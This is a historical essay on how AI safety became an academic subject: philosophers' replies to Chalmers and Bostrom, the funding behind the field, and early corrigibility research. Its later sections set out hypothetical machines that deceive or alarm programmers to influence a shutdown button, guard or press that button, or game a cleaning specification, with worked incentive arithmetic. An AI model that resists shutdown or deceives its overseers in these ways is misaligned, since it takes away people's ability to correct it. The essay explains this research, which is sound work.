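The *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, which had published the article, invited responses and received 26. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers counted four that wholeheartedly expected a singularity, about eleven that leaned that way or discussed it with sympathy, three that were mildly sceptical and about seven that were completely sceptical. The reception was friendly, but the contributors included Ray Kurzweil and a researcher at the Singularity Institute, so it is weak evidence of what philosophers in general believed.

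Nine of the contributors were academic philosophers, and most of them wrote about the parts of the subject closest to their existing work rather than about danger. Richard Brown and Dennett wrote about consciousness. Susan Schneider, Joseph Corabi and Barry Dainton discussed personal identity, which comes into question if somebody copies your brain onto a computer. Eric Steinhart wrote about connections with theology. Two AI researchers and an economist wrote the three articles on how to get a good outcome.

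Some critics attacked the argument itself. The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that ever smaller gains approach a limit, and that nobody can extend a method forever. Chalmers answered that he had stipulated gains of at least a fixed size, and that he needed an extendible method only for the short step from AI to AI+. Both answers are correct, but stipulating such gains doesn't show that real machines would keep making them. Chalmers admitted that he had no knockdown argument, but he thought it would be extremely surprising if evolution had come close to the limit of possible intelligence. He added that speed alone might be enough. A machine that did in one second what the Manhattan Project's scientists did in five years would be far beyond us even if its ideas were no better than theirs.

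The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord argued from the theory of computation that ordinary AI could never lead to AI++, because an ordinary computer cannot create a machine that belongs to a more powerful class of computer. Chalmers replied that the class of a computer is a poor measure of intelligence. A mouse and Einstein may well belong to the same class, and Bringsjord's argument does not show that Einstein was near the top of it.

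The economist Robin Hanson complained that the conclusion was too weak to matter, because people are becoming more intelligent anyway. Average IQ scores have risen by about three points a decade. Chalmers calculated that at that rate they would rise by 90 points in 300 years, which is much less than the difference between a mouse and a human.

Two sympathisers, Carl Shulman and Bostrom, raised the most damaging objection. They pointed out that intelligent life may be so hard to evolve that it appears on hardly any planets. We would still find ourselves on one of those planets, because there is nobody on the others. Our own evolution would then tell us little about whether engineers could create intelligence. Chalmers discussed some evidence against this objection, such as the separate evolution of intelligence in octopuses, but gave the evolutionary argument only a secondary role and relied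 mainly on brain simulation.

McDermott and Dennett also thought that people should worry about other things first, environmental catastrophe for McDermott and our dependence on the internet for Dennett. Chalmers answered that even a 1 per cent chance of a singularity within a century would justify having a hundred people think hard about it, which would leave millions free to think about the environment.

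Chalmers was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 had concentrated on the proportionality thesis. The best challenge to it came from a teacher in one of his audiences, who applied Good's reasoning to the classroom. Suppose we train a "superteacher" who is better than any existing teacher at every teaching activity, including training teachers. The superteacher could then train an even better one, and so on, leading to a "teaching explosion". Hardly anyone would believe this. Chalmers suggested that the limits of pupils' brains would soon bring diminishing returns, and that a defender of the original argument would have to explain why machine design was different.

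### *Superintelligence* and its two theses

Chalmers had mainly argued that superintelligence was coming. Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, published by Oxford University Press in 2014, was about what would happen once it arrived. Bostrom argued that the first superintelligent machine might gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to dominate the world. The outcome would then depend on the machine's goals, so his argument relied on the two theses from his 2012 paper.

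The orthogonality thesis is that how intelligent a machine is places almost no limit on what its final goal could be. The instrumental convergence thesis is that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain means because these serve a wide range of goals. Bostrom's list of such means includes survival, resources, the protection of present goals, greater intelligence and better technology.

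Someone could accept both theses and still believe that engineers will give machines harmless goals. Bostrom's argument that disaster is the likely default also relies on the decisive lead and on the claim that human values are very hard to specify.

In *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality*, Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon (2022) objected that the argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that machines will escape human control refers to general intelligence, the kind that lets people do almost everything they do, while the claim that this intelligence could serve any goal refers only to skill at finding means to ends. They argued that a generally intelligent being could also reflect on its goals and drop a stupid one. Müller knew the argument well, since he had run much of the Oxford institute's conference programme on AI.

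Bostrom has a fairly good answer. If skill at finding means to ends includes science, strategy and persuasion, a machine would need nothing more to be dangerous, and the argument could use this narrower meaning of intelligence throughout. A machine might also be able to examine a goal without having a reason to drop it. But Müller and Cannon would still ask whether a machine could be that good at science and persuasion without the wider kind of understanding.

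Steve Petersen accepted far more of Bostrom's book and tried to use its premises to argue against its conclusion. *Superintelligence as superethical* (Petersen 2016) starts from Bostrom's view that nobody can write out a complex goal in code. Even "maximise paperclips" leaves open whether staples count, whether a clip 20 nanometres long counts, and whether a clip counts if nobody could ever use it because the machine has turned all the paper and all the people into more clips. The paper argues that a machine with any but the simplest goal would have to work out for itself what the goal meant.

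A superintelligence can't do this by checking the goal against a deeper one, since the deeper one would then be its real goal. Petersen suggests that it would instead do what people do when they try to decide what they really want, which is to look for the most coherent way to fit their aims together with everything they believe. He thinks this kind of reasoning makes a superintelligence more likely to be ethical than Bostrom allows.

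Petersen supported this with an example from the moral philosopher Derek Parfit. Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday, and so would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference was irrational in itself. Bostrom replied that the man might still be excellent at finding means to his ends, which is all "intelligence" means in the orthogonality thesis.

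Petersen answers with a point from the philosopher Sharon Street. When Tuesday comes, it is no longer in the future, so the patient will try to cancel the painful operation. She would therefore have to arrange in advance to be forced into it, perhaps by hiring thugs to drag her to the hospital. Bostrom says that intelligent agents tend to protect their present goals from change, but this patient's goals change twice a week. Petersen argues that she is therefore also bad at means-end reasoning by Bostrom's own standard.

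This is a clever use of Bostrom's second thesis against his first, but it rules out only goals that conflict with themselves over time, so it doesn't rule out the wish to fill the world with paperclips. Petersen mentions another philosopher's example of a perfectly coherent Caligula who wants as much suffering as possible, and agrees that coherence alone may not make anyone good. His argument also applies best to complex goals, so a machine with a very simple goal could still be dangerous.

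### A fellowship and a special issue

For several years after 2014, professional philosophers published little work of this kind. The amount grew quickly after the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, ran a fellowship in 2023 that paid academic philosophers to spend seven months working on risks from advanced AI. *Philosophical Studies*, one of the leading journals of analytic philosophy, then published a special issue on AI safety. Its guest editors were Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, a Rutgers philosopher and former fellow, and Dan Hendrycks, the center's director.

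In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, one of the best-known papers in the issue, David Thorstad (2024) attacks the argument by examining the growth assumptions that Chalmers had wanted his critics to discuss. Thorstad points out that ideas often become harder to find as a field advances. He cites an estimate that keeping up the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip took about 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. He adds that a process can grow only as fast as its slowest essential part, and that growth in computing power has often produced much slower growth in what computers can do. He concludes that neither Chalmers nor Bostrom had given enough evidence that self-improvement would lead to an explosion.

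A supporter could reply that these figures describe research by people, whose numbers grow slowly. If machines do the research, running more copies can add a million researchers. Progress could then speed up even if ideas became 18 times harder to find. That depends on whether the supply of machine researchers grows faster than the difficulty of the work, and engineers can measure both. So Thorstad's case is strong against an argument based on reasoning alone, but new evidence about AI's role in research could weaken or strengthen it.

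J. Dmitri Gallow, another of the fellows, tested the instrumental convergence thesis with decision theory. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), he supposes that a perfectly rational agent gets its desires at random and asks whether it will favour some kinds of choices anyway. He finds that it tends to leave less to chance, to protect its desires from change, and to choose options that give it more choices later.

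To illustrate the last of these, suppose an agent must choose between two doors. One leads to a single room, and the other to a hall with a choice of three rooms. If each of the four rooms is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, there is a three in four chance that it will pick the hall. But Gallow finds no general tendency to pursue the other means on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources, and thinks his results give at best weak support to the prediction of catastrophe. Bostrom's defenders can object that engineers build machines to get things done rather than giving them goals at random, and that having resources and staying switched on help with most jobs.

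Elliott Thornley, who was also a fellow, worked on a problem that researchers at MIRI and the Oxford institute had described in a 2015 workshop paper. The problem is to build a machine that does its job well, shuts down when somebody presses a button, and doesn't try to influence whether anyone presses it. In *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), Thornley proves three theorems showing that agents with quite ordinary-looking preferences will often try to cause or prevent the button press, even when they must give something up to do so.

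Suppose a robot collects coins. If it prefers a late shutdown to an early one, it has a reason to guard its shutdown button, and if it prefers an early one, it has a reason to press the button itself. The obvious solution fails even if the robot is made exactly indifferent between five coins before an early shutdown and five before a late one, because it will still prefer a late shutdown that brings a sixth coin, and will guard the button to get it.

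Thornley proposes giving the robot no preference between early and late shutdowns, even if one of them brings it an extra coin. Similarly, a person who can't choose between two very different careers usually still can't choose if one of them pays a pound more, whereas the extra pound would decide the matter for someone who was exactly indifferent. The robot would still prefer six coins to five if the shutdown came at the same time in both cases. Thornley and several colleagues have since trained simple agents in this way in small simulated worlds. Philosophers can find this work useful, or try to prove a fourth theorem, without believing that superintelligence is near.

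In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), also in *Philosophical Studies*, Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues that people have concentrated too much on a sudden takeover by AI. A series of smaller harms, such as manipulation, insecurity and the decay of institutions, might instead weaken society until one more shock did irreversible damage.

Some philosophers now take the danger as their starting point and ask how humanity could survive it. In *AI Survival Stories* (2025), Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne describe four ways this might happen. Technical barriers may stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, people may ban the research, powerful machines may have goals that spare us, or we may reliably detect and disable machines whose goals don't. Humanity dies out only if all four fail. If each has an even chance of working once the previous ones have failed, the chance of extinction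 is one in sixteen. That figure depends entirely on the guessed probabilities, but the list makes it easier to see where two people disagree.

Cappelen and his co-authors also suggest that preventing small accidents might make a catastrophe more likely, since without a frightening accident people may never support a ban. In their reply, *Automation and Its Discontents*, Sterri and Skjelbred object that a useful accident may never come, because a dangerous machine might behave well until it was too powerful to stop. They propose using workers' anger over lost jobs to create demand for a ban on advanced AI. In the short run, they write, this might even mean supporting faster automation and opposing measures that soften its effects.

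Sterri and Skjelbred admit that their plan is ethically dubious and might bring authoritarians to power. They also see that it could defeat itself if workers found out about it, which publishing it makes more likely. Their paper is an unusually clear example of how far some philosophers have moved, because they take the goal of preventing an existential catastrophe for granted and argue only about tactics.

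### Why Oxford closed the institute

While more philosophers were taking up the subject, the Future of Humanity Institute, its oldest home in academic philosophy, was in decline. The institute had become well funded after *Superintelligence*. In 2018 Open Philanthropy gave it £13.3 million, part of what was then the largest donation in the philosophy faculty's history, and at its peak it had about 40 staff. In 2020 the faculty stopped it from hiring and raising money, so much of the grant went unspent. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

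In its closing statement, the Future of Humanity Institute blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" in the faculty. Its staff once counted 308 emails needed to get one small grant into the institute's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. Still, Sandberg concedes that the institute put too little effort into university politics and several times misjudged how other parts of Oxford would take its messages. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former colleague, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative".

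The university has said much less. In its statement to Ough, it said it regularly considers "the best structures for conducting our academic research" and recognised the institute's important contribution. According to Bostrom, the university told him it did not have the capacity to manage the institute.

In January 2023, Bostrom published an apology for a racist email he had written in 1996, because he had learned that a critic was about to release it. The university suspended him and investigated. In August it told him that it did not consider him a racist and accepted his apology as sincere. Bostrom reports that the university denied any connection between the email and the closure. The conflict began before the scandal, since the ban on hiring started about two years before the email came out.

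Most of the evidence about this conflict comes from one side. Ough relied heavily on former staff, the chair of the faculty declined to comment, and the magazine that published Ough's article receives money from Open Philanthropy. Probably the most useful explanation comes from Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, who said that the faculty valued papers in prestigious journals that other philosophers cited, while the institute valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". By the end, the institute also employed many more non-philosophers than philosophers.

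Dislike of the subject is a weaker explanation for the Future of Humanity Institute's closure, because the Global Priorities Institute also studied humanity's long-term future, belonged to the same faculty and stayed open longer. Ough describes the Global Priorities Institute as less eccentric and easier for academics to understand.

### Questions or conclusions?

Philosophers adopted the questions much more widely than the conclusions. Chalmers's paper took the subject through the first two steps on the scale of uptake, since a respected philosopher published on it and others replied. Thornley's theorems and Gallow's decision theory took it to the third step, where members of a field do the research themselves. The argument for existential risk has clearly reached the second step, because philosophers write detailed replies to it. Some, such as Sterri and Skjelbred, have built on it, but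 Thorstad, Gallow, and Müller and Cannon all think its supporters have claimed too much.

Philosophy has done least on the fourth step, posts and courses. Oxford created many posts, but donors and research grants paid for them, nearly all were temporary, and they no longer exist. Sandberg reports that it was almost impossible to appoint senior people from other disciplines. The institute funded doctoral students from 2018, but it chose them from across the university, not only from philosophy.

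The fellowship explains much of the growth since 2023, which would probably have been slower without the money. Gallow and Thornley both developed their papers as fellows, and the director of the organisation that paid them co-edited the issue the papers appeared in. Philosophers who applied were presumably interested already, but most academics have teaching and research plans of their own, and seven paid months gave them time to take up a new topic.

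The funding doesn't seem to have produced agreement, however. The special issue included Gallow's doubts and Thorstad's attack, and Thorstad had begun his paper at the Global Priorities Institute, which also depended on donors close to effective altruism. The fellowship also can't explain Chalmers's article, which came out thirteen years earlier. The fellowship began only weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, when many philosophers would have started thinking about AI anyway.

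Philosophy is also a good test of Fujimura's idea that researchers move to problems they can finish. Philosophers need no laboratory or dataset, so from 2010 any of them could have written a paper on the proportionality thesis, which Chalmers had said his argument might depend on. Hardly anyone did for more than a decade, which suggests that a doable problem is not enough to attract researchers when few colleagues are working on it and nobody is funding it.

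## What did prominent scientists and donors' money achieve?

Bostrom and Chalmers got philosophers to consider the argument about superintelligence, but neither had much standing with the researchers who built AI systems. Those researchers listened to eminent colleagues in their field, and groups of them met to discuss the long-term future of AI in 2009 and again in January 2015. Little changed for several years after the first meeting, but within six months of the second, 37 teams had won grants for research on making AI safe and beneficial. Several people attended both meetings, so comparing them is a useful test of Frickel and Gross's conditions for success.

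### The 2009 panel

In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of AAAI, set up a panel on long-term AI futures and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, including Tom Mitchell, who wrote a standard machine-learning textbook, and Andrew Ng and Sebastian Thrun of Stanford. Nobody on the list worked for the Singularity Institute or the Future of Humanity Institute.

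After months of emails and phone calls, the panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar, in California. Molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the safety of recombinant DNA, which is made by joining genetic material from different organisms. Horvitz and Selman (2009) welcome the parallel in their interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*. But they stress that the biologists' field was moving so fast that they had recently paused some experiments, while AI researchers openly called their own progress somewhat disappointing.

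One of the panel's three subgroups considered the radical scenarios. Its members were sceptical about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control. They suggested telling people outside the field that such outcomes were unlikely, and focusing on nearer problems. But they also wanted more research on how to understand and verify what complex systems might do, and some wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion". The other subgroups discussed subjects such as privacy, criminal uses of AI and legal liability.

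Horvitz and Selman did a mild form of boundary work when they contrasted the opinions of experts with those of futurists and science-fiction writers, but there is no sign that anybody lost a grant or a conference place as a result. The episode counts more against the idea that AI safety began with discontented insiders, because some of the most respected people in AI had examined the argument and most of them were not worried.

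The panel did have a delayed effect. *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) traces Stanford's century-long study of AI back to the panel, and the study's topics include loss of control of AI systems.

### A weekend in Puerto Rico

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit founded in 2014 whose president is the physicist Max Tegmark, held its conference in San Juan from 2 to 5 January 2015. The organising committee included Horvitz, Selman, Stuart Russell and the three founders of DeepMind. Jaan Tallinn, who already gave money to MIRI, helped pay for the conference. The group photograph in the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) shows about 80 people, including Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Muehlhauser, Elon Musk, professors of computer science, economists and lawyers. It also shows Bill Hibbard, whose paper the machine ethicists had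 rejected ten years earlier.

The organisers barred journalists, and nobody could share another person's remarks without permission. They wanted candid discussion, in which a researcher could admit to being worried, or to finding the subject silly, without being quoted in a newspaper. The programme left more than two hours free each afternoon on Saturday and Sunday for small groups on the beach. It opened with law, economics and the prospects for human-level AI. The session "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" came late on Sunday, after people who disagreed about it had spent two days together. Because of the secrecy, outsiders can't tell who changed their minds.

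The institute released an open letter on 11 January, as Galef (2015) reports in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*. Its signatories recommended research to make increasingly capable AI "robust and beneficial", and explained that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), mentions neither extinction nor superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Yann LeCun of Facebook could both sign it, though LeCun became one of the best-known critics of the argument for existential risk. At least eight members of the 2009 panel also signed. The letter had nearly 7,000 signatures by the time AAAI reprinted it in its magazine. The signatures are good evidence that AI researchers accepted that there was a research problem, but almost no evidence of what the signatories thought about the danger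 to humanity.

### The list of research priorities

The letter came with a longer document of the same title by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016). Daniel Dewey was then a researcher at Bostrom's institute. They start with jobs, self-driving cars, weapons and privacy, and then divide the technical work into four parts:

- **Verification:** did I build the system right?
- **Validity:** did I build the right system?
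- **Security:** can I keep unauthorised people from manipulating it?
- **Control:** if I built it wrong, can I still fix it?

Their example of a validity problem is a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. It repeatedly empties its container onto the floor and cleans up the same dirt. Because the robot meets its specification, proving that it does would not reveal the designer's mistake, which was failing to ask for a clean floor instead.

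The second half of the document uses the same four headings for machines that might surpass people at most kinds of thinking. Under "control", for instance, it cites Bostrom and MIRI on machines that resist being switched off. This framing is skilful because a reader who has just accepted the vacuum cleaner example as a normal engineering problem is then shown the superintelligent machine as a harder case of the same problem.

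Russell and his co-authors argue that a non-negligible probability of such machines is enough to justify a modest investment, just as people insure their homes without expecting a fire. But a homeowner can usually count on the insurer to pay, while nobody in 2015 knew whether research done before the machines existed would apply to them once they were built.

They also quote the 2009 panel somewhat selectively. They include its scepticism about an intelligence explosion and its support for more research, but they replace its scepticism about loss of control with an ellipsis and leave out the suggestion to reassure the public.

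### Why the 2015 meeting achieved more

Selman attended both meetings and gave his own explanation in Puerto Rico. According to his slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, AI researchers in 2009 thought the warnings were alarmist and noticed that they came from outside the field. Five years later, a good fraction of them felt differently, mainly because machines were starting to see and hear. Neural networks, which many researchers had abandoned, worked well with far more data and computing power, and companies such as Google were investing on an unprecedented scale.

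On this account, many researchers had changed their minds before the Puerto Rico meeting. That change is probably the most important reason for their support, because in 2009 the people whose signatures mattered most were recommending reassurance. But it doesn't explain why they supported safety research in particular, and Selman saw no consensus on what to do. The organisers had a letter and a list of projects ready for people who were newly interested and unsure how to act.

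Soon after the conference, Musk promised the institute $10 million. In *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, Kumar (2015) quotes him as saying, "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". Musk probably didn't need persuading about the danger, since he had spoken in the session on the intelligence explosion, but the letter could show him that respected scientists were willing to do the research. The 2009 panel had also recommended research, but its interim report announced no funding for it.

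### The 2015 grants

Nearly 300 teams applied for grants from the Future of Life Institute, which announced in July 2015 that it planned to give about $7 million to 37 of them. Its *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* later put the total at $6.5 million. Most of the money came from Musk. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 because it thought good proposals would otherwise go unfunded and knew of no earlier grant programme that explicitly tried to pay mainstream academics to work on AI safety.

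Manuela Veloso, a former president of AAAI, got a grant to make AI systems explain their decisions. Tom Dietterich, its president at the time, studied how a system could detect a situation its designers had not foreseen, and then act cautiously or ask for help. Both had sat on the 2009 panel. Russell and others worked on inferring people's preferences from their behaviour. Grants also funded research on autonomous weapons and on the economic effects of AI. Most of these projects did not require a machine-learning researcher to have a view about extinction.

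The movement's own members also received large grants. A policy research centre under Bostrom was awarded $1.5 million, more than a fifth of the total, according to the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*. The Oxford Martin School's *£1 million grant for research into long-term impacts of artificial intelligence* (2015) reports that Oxford expected its share to make the Future of Humanity Institute the world's largest research institute on the long-term prospect of smarter-than-human AI.

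When Open Philanthropy reviewed the results after eighteen months, the recipients had published 43 peer-reviewed papers and organised or taken part in 87 workshops. Dewey thought that four projects were particularly likely to help the field grow, and that nine others looked promising and would probably not have happened without the programme. Together, these thirteen made up about a third of the total. Dewey was not a neutral judge, because he had helped to run the competition before joining Open Philanthropy.

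The review also reported a growing worry that some researchers were relabelling work they would have done anyway as safety research. Bostrom had warned the funder about this in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Nick Bostrom* (May 2015). He advised it to pick capable people with a real interest in the problem, and to favour stranger questions that nobody else would fund. Relabelled work could still help the field gain legitimacy, however, because a student who saw well-known professors publishing on "AI safety" would think it a normal subject, even if the work itself had not changed.

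The grants were also small. Many ran for three years at about $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy expected one graduate student to cost. The organisers had told finalists that proposals under $100,000 were more likely to succeed, and some strong applicants from leading institutions withdrew. Open Philanthropy suspected that this was partly why so few of the winning projects involved deep learning, the method behind the recent progress that had made AI safety seem urgent.

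### Stuart Russell and the Berkeley center

Critics could dismiss Bostrom as a philosopher and Yudkowsky as an amateur, but Russell had co-written the textbook from which many of them had learned AI. By 2013 he was speaking publicly about the danger, and in April 2014 he wrote an article about it with Tegmark and the physicist Stephen Hawking. In the list of priorities, he and his co-authors criticized the aims of their own field, writing that AI research had concentrated on techniques that were neutral with respect to purpose.

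Russell spoke out before safety research spread in the field, which makes him the best evidence in AI for Frickel and Gross's proposition about high-status insiders. But he had joined an existing movement, and most of the other eminent signatories came later and asked for less. He was also not a leader in deep learning, and some younger researchers in that area thought his work was old-fashioned.

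Russell's standing also helped the subject reach public funding. An official at the US National Science Foundation contacted him, partly because of the open letter, and he argued for language similar to the letter's in one of the foundation's calls for proposals. Open Philanthropy concluded that academics like him had more influence on government agencies than it had expected.

On 29 August 2016, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016), Open Philanthropy gave the University of California, Berkeley, $5,555,550 over five years to launch a center led by Russell. Open Philanthropy (2016) said it knew of no mainstream academic as senior as Russell who was so focused on the risks it cared about most. It hoped a well-funded center at a major university would give work on these risks a secure place in machine learning and a place where researchers could meet and perhaps change careers.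 Its staff gave even odds that within two years the center would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation.

Russell already had other grants, including about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, but had committed most of the money from them or soon would. Open Philanthropy understood that he would not announce a center without substantial new funding, so the center probably depended on its grant. In 2021 Open Philanthropy renewed its support with $11,955,246 over another five years. It also reports giving a publicity firm $17,000 to promote Russell's book *Human Compatible*.

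The center had an advantage over the Future of Humanity Institute, where most jobs were fixed-term. Russell, Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan were already professors at Berkeley. Donors could pay for their students and their time, but if the donations stopped, the professors would keep their posts and could go on supervising students.

### Paying students

Open Philanthropy also paid to recruit students directly. By July 2023 it had spent nearly half a billion dollars on developing talent to work on the risk from rogue AI, the Anchorage Daily News reported. The money went to research grants, think tanks, prizes and YouTube channels. Over about eighteen months, AI safety groups had appeared on about 20 campuses in the United States and Europe. A student who led a group could earn up to $80,000 a year from a new fellowship, plus $14,500 towards health insurance. The group could get another $100,000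 a year for its costs.

Gabriel Mukobi, who started Stanford's group in 2022, had at first found it hard to believe that AI could wipe out humanity. He came to believe it after joining the university's effective altruism club and watching AI improve. About 100 students completed his group's discussion courses. Because some people considered the field disreputable, he wrote in his plan for the group, "we'll prioritize students and avoid targeted outreach to unaligned AI professors".

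His story supports the idea that movements grow through repeated contact, although other students recruited him rather than a supervisor. János Kramár followed a similar path. He visited the Singularity Institute in 2010, organised two of its successor's workshops in Boston in 2014 and then joined the Future of Life Institute, according to the participants' biographies in that institute's *The Future of AI* (2015). Three doctoral students at the Puerto Rico conference, Paul Christiano, Owain Evans and Jacob Steinhardt, won grants that summer, and Steinhardt used some of the money for a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference in 2016. But the organisers had presumably invited them because they were already interested, and a few careers can't show how most researchers entered the field. When a fellowship pays $80,000, it is also hard to separate the effect of the contact from the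 effect of the salary.

Stanford itself moved more slowly. Mukobi's seminar counted for credit, but students ran it. In 2023 the computer science department was preparing an alignment course under a postdoctoral fellow. The Stanford scholar Paul Edwards said it would be "a regular Stanford class". With courses like that and Berkeley's center, the research problem began to reach the top of the scale of uptake.

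### What the money may cost

Edwards and the epidemiologist Steve Luby had received more than $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy for an initiative on existential risk. Edwards still thought climate change was a bigger threat than rogue AI, though ChatGPT had convinced him that there should be room to think about AI safety. He worried that comments on web forums were replacing expert review, in what he called an "alternate universe where the academic world is being cut out".

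Others suspected the donors of changing the subject. Timnit Gebru, who used to co-lead Google's team on ethical AI, said that "the conversation is just hijacked". She and other AI ethicists argued that talk of extinction drew attention from present harms, such as racist mortgage algorithms and models trained on artists' work without payment. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, answered that algorithmic racism deserved a strong response, but that both kinds of problem arise when AI systems don't behave as their programmers intended. That explanation fits a mortgage program that turns out to be biased, but not the artists' complaint, because a company that trains a model on their work is getting what it wants.

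Even a donor who never interferes can make an agenda one-sided by choosing whom to fund. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, describe an elite-led movement with close ties to its major donors, and mention the criticism that AI safety is a "near-monoculture". The 2015 grants covered a fairly broad range of work by comparison, perhaps because a panel of reviewers chose the projects and the organisers had also asked for proposals on law and economics.

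The sums are now far larger. Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, about 50 times the whole 2015 programme. These totals cover much more than universities. The largest grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new research organisation under Geoffrey Irving. Another $10 million will help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute to interest leading mathematicians in AI safety. Coefficient Giving approved that grant 12 days after the first conversation. Few universities could act that quickly, so ambitious researchers now have less reason to wait for a university.

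Coefficient Giving chose its new name to show that it works with many donors. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that donors other than Good Ventures, its main backer, gave more than $200 million through it in 2025. That makes the field less dependent on one fortune, but many of the donors' fortunes could fall together. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported that the next wave of donations depended on AI companies' stock-market listings. Anthropic has since gone public. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks what would happen if the leading AI companies lost 80 per cent of their value, and suspects that Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder behind Good Ventures, are also heavily invested in AI. If so, some of the people who study whether these companies' products are dangerous are funded by fortunes that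 grow when the companies do well.

One commenter on Chen's questions thought a crash might not matter much, because money for safety would be worth less if AI had stalled. But a doctoral student halfway through a thesis would still need a salary.

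## Which safety problems did machine-learning researchers take up?

Donors could fund doctoral students, but the students also needed problems that supervisors and reviewers would recognise as research. Two groups offered such problems in 2015 and 2016. MIRI wanted mathematics that would still hold for machines far more capable than people. Six machine-learning researchers, four of them at Google or OpenAI, proposed experiments on the kind of system they were already building.

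### A machine that lets people switch it off

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call a machine corrigible if it tolerates, or preferably helps with, its makers' attempts to correct it. They study the simplest kind of correction, the shutdown button that Thornley later wrote about. A utility function gives every outcome a score, which the machine tries to maximise. They look for one that would make the machine do its job, obey the button, not try to influence whether anyone presses it, and ensure that any machine it builds obeys the button too.

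A programmer can easily stop a simple machine, but stopping one is harder when it can plan around the shutdown button. Suppose a machine scores 100 points for doing its job and 20 for shutting down, and there is an even chance that the programmers will press the button. If it doesn't interfere, its expected score is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20 = 60 points. Now suppose it can deceive the programmers, which lowers its score for the job to 95 but cuts the chance of a shutdown to 10 per cent. Its expected score is then 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 20 = 87.5 points, so it has an incentive to deceive them.

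A higher score for shutting down creates the opposite problem. If shutting down is worth 150 points, the machine's expected score is 125 when it leaves the programmers alone. If it spends the same 5 points on alarming them, so that they press the button nine times out of ten, its expected score rises to 144.5. Soares and colleagues prove general versions of both results. They add that a machine that cannot reach its own button might do harm on purpose to get people to press it.

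In this example, a score of exactly 100 removes both incentives. But Burden explains that an indifferent machine then has reason to take large risks and force a shutdown in all but the best outcomes. If a gamble has even odds of earning 200 points or nothing, the machine can take it, force a shutdown whenever it is losing, and earn 150 points on average.

Soares and his co-authors also reject adding a penalty for deception, because the machine would still gain by finding some kind of deception that the penalty did not cover. They compare such a penalty to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a cooling element. They acknowledge that they have no solution that meets every requirement.

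The paper appeared at a workshop on AI and ethics at AAAI's 2015 conference, as MIRI's *New paper* (2014) announced. A workshop is a small meeting attached to a conference. Reviewing is usually lighter than for the main conference, and hiring committees give workshop papers much less credit.

Russell's group at Berkeley tried another approach to the problem in *The Off-Switch Game*, published in the proceedings of a leading AI conference in 2017. Their robot is unsure what its owner wants. Suppose its plan is equally likely to gain the owner 10 points or lose the owner 10. If the robot acts at once, the average result is zero. If it waits and leaves the off switch alone, the owner will stop the bad plan and allow the good one, for an average of 5 points. The robot therefore benefits from being easy to switch off.

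Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objected that this incentive can disappear if the programmers make a mistake in the reward function. For example, a robot that wrongly rules out the possibility that its plan is harmful learns nothing when its owner tries to switch it off. A later paper by philosophers, *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024), suggests giving a machine the final goal of being shut down, so that if it ever escaped control it would shut itself down instead of gathering resources. The proposal has to address the risk that such a machine would do harm to get people to shut it down.

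### Computer scientists review MIRI's mathematics

Most of MIRI's programme, which it called "agent foundations", was more abstract than the shutdown button. Much of it was about logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about questions that mathematics already settles. For example, nobody knows whether the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π is a 7. Ordinary probability theory therefore gives this a probability of 0 or 1, but a sensible person who had to bet would say about one in ten. MIRI wanted a theory of such guesses because it expected any advanced machine to reason about calculations too long to carry out, including those of its own successors.

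In 2016 Open Philanthropy organised an unusually thorough review of this work. MIRI supplied five of its best results from about the previous 18 months. Seven computer science professors, a graduate student and four of Open Philanthropy's own technical advisers reviewed them, and Daniel Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand the programme. The outside reviewers did not see the fifth result, on "logical induction", because MIRI had not yet written it up and asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential.

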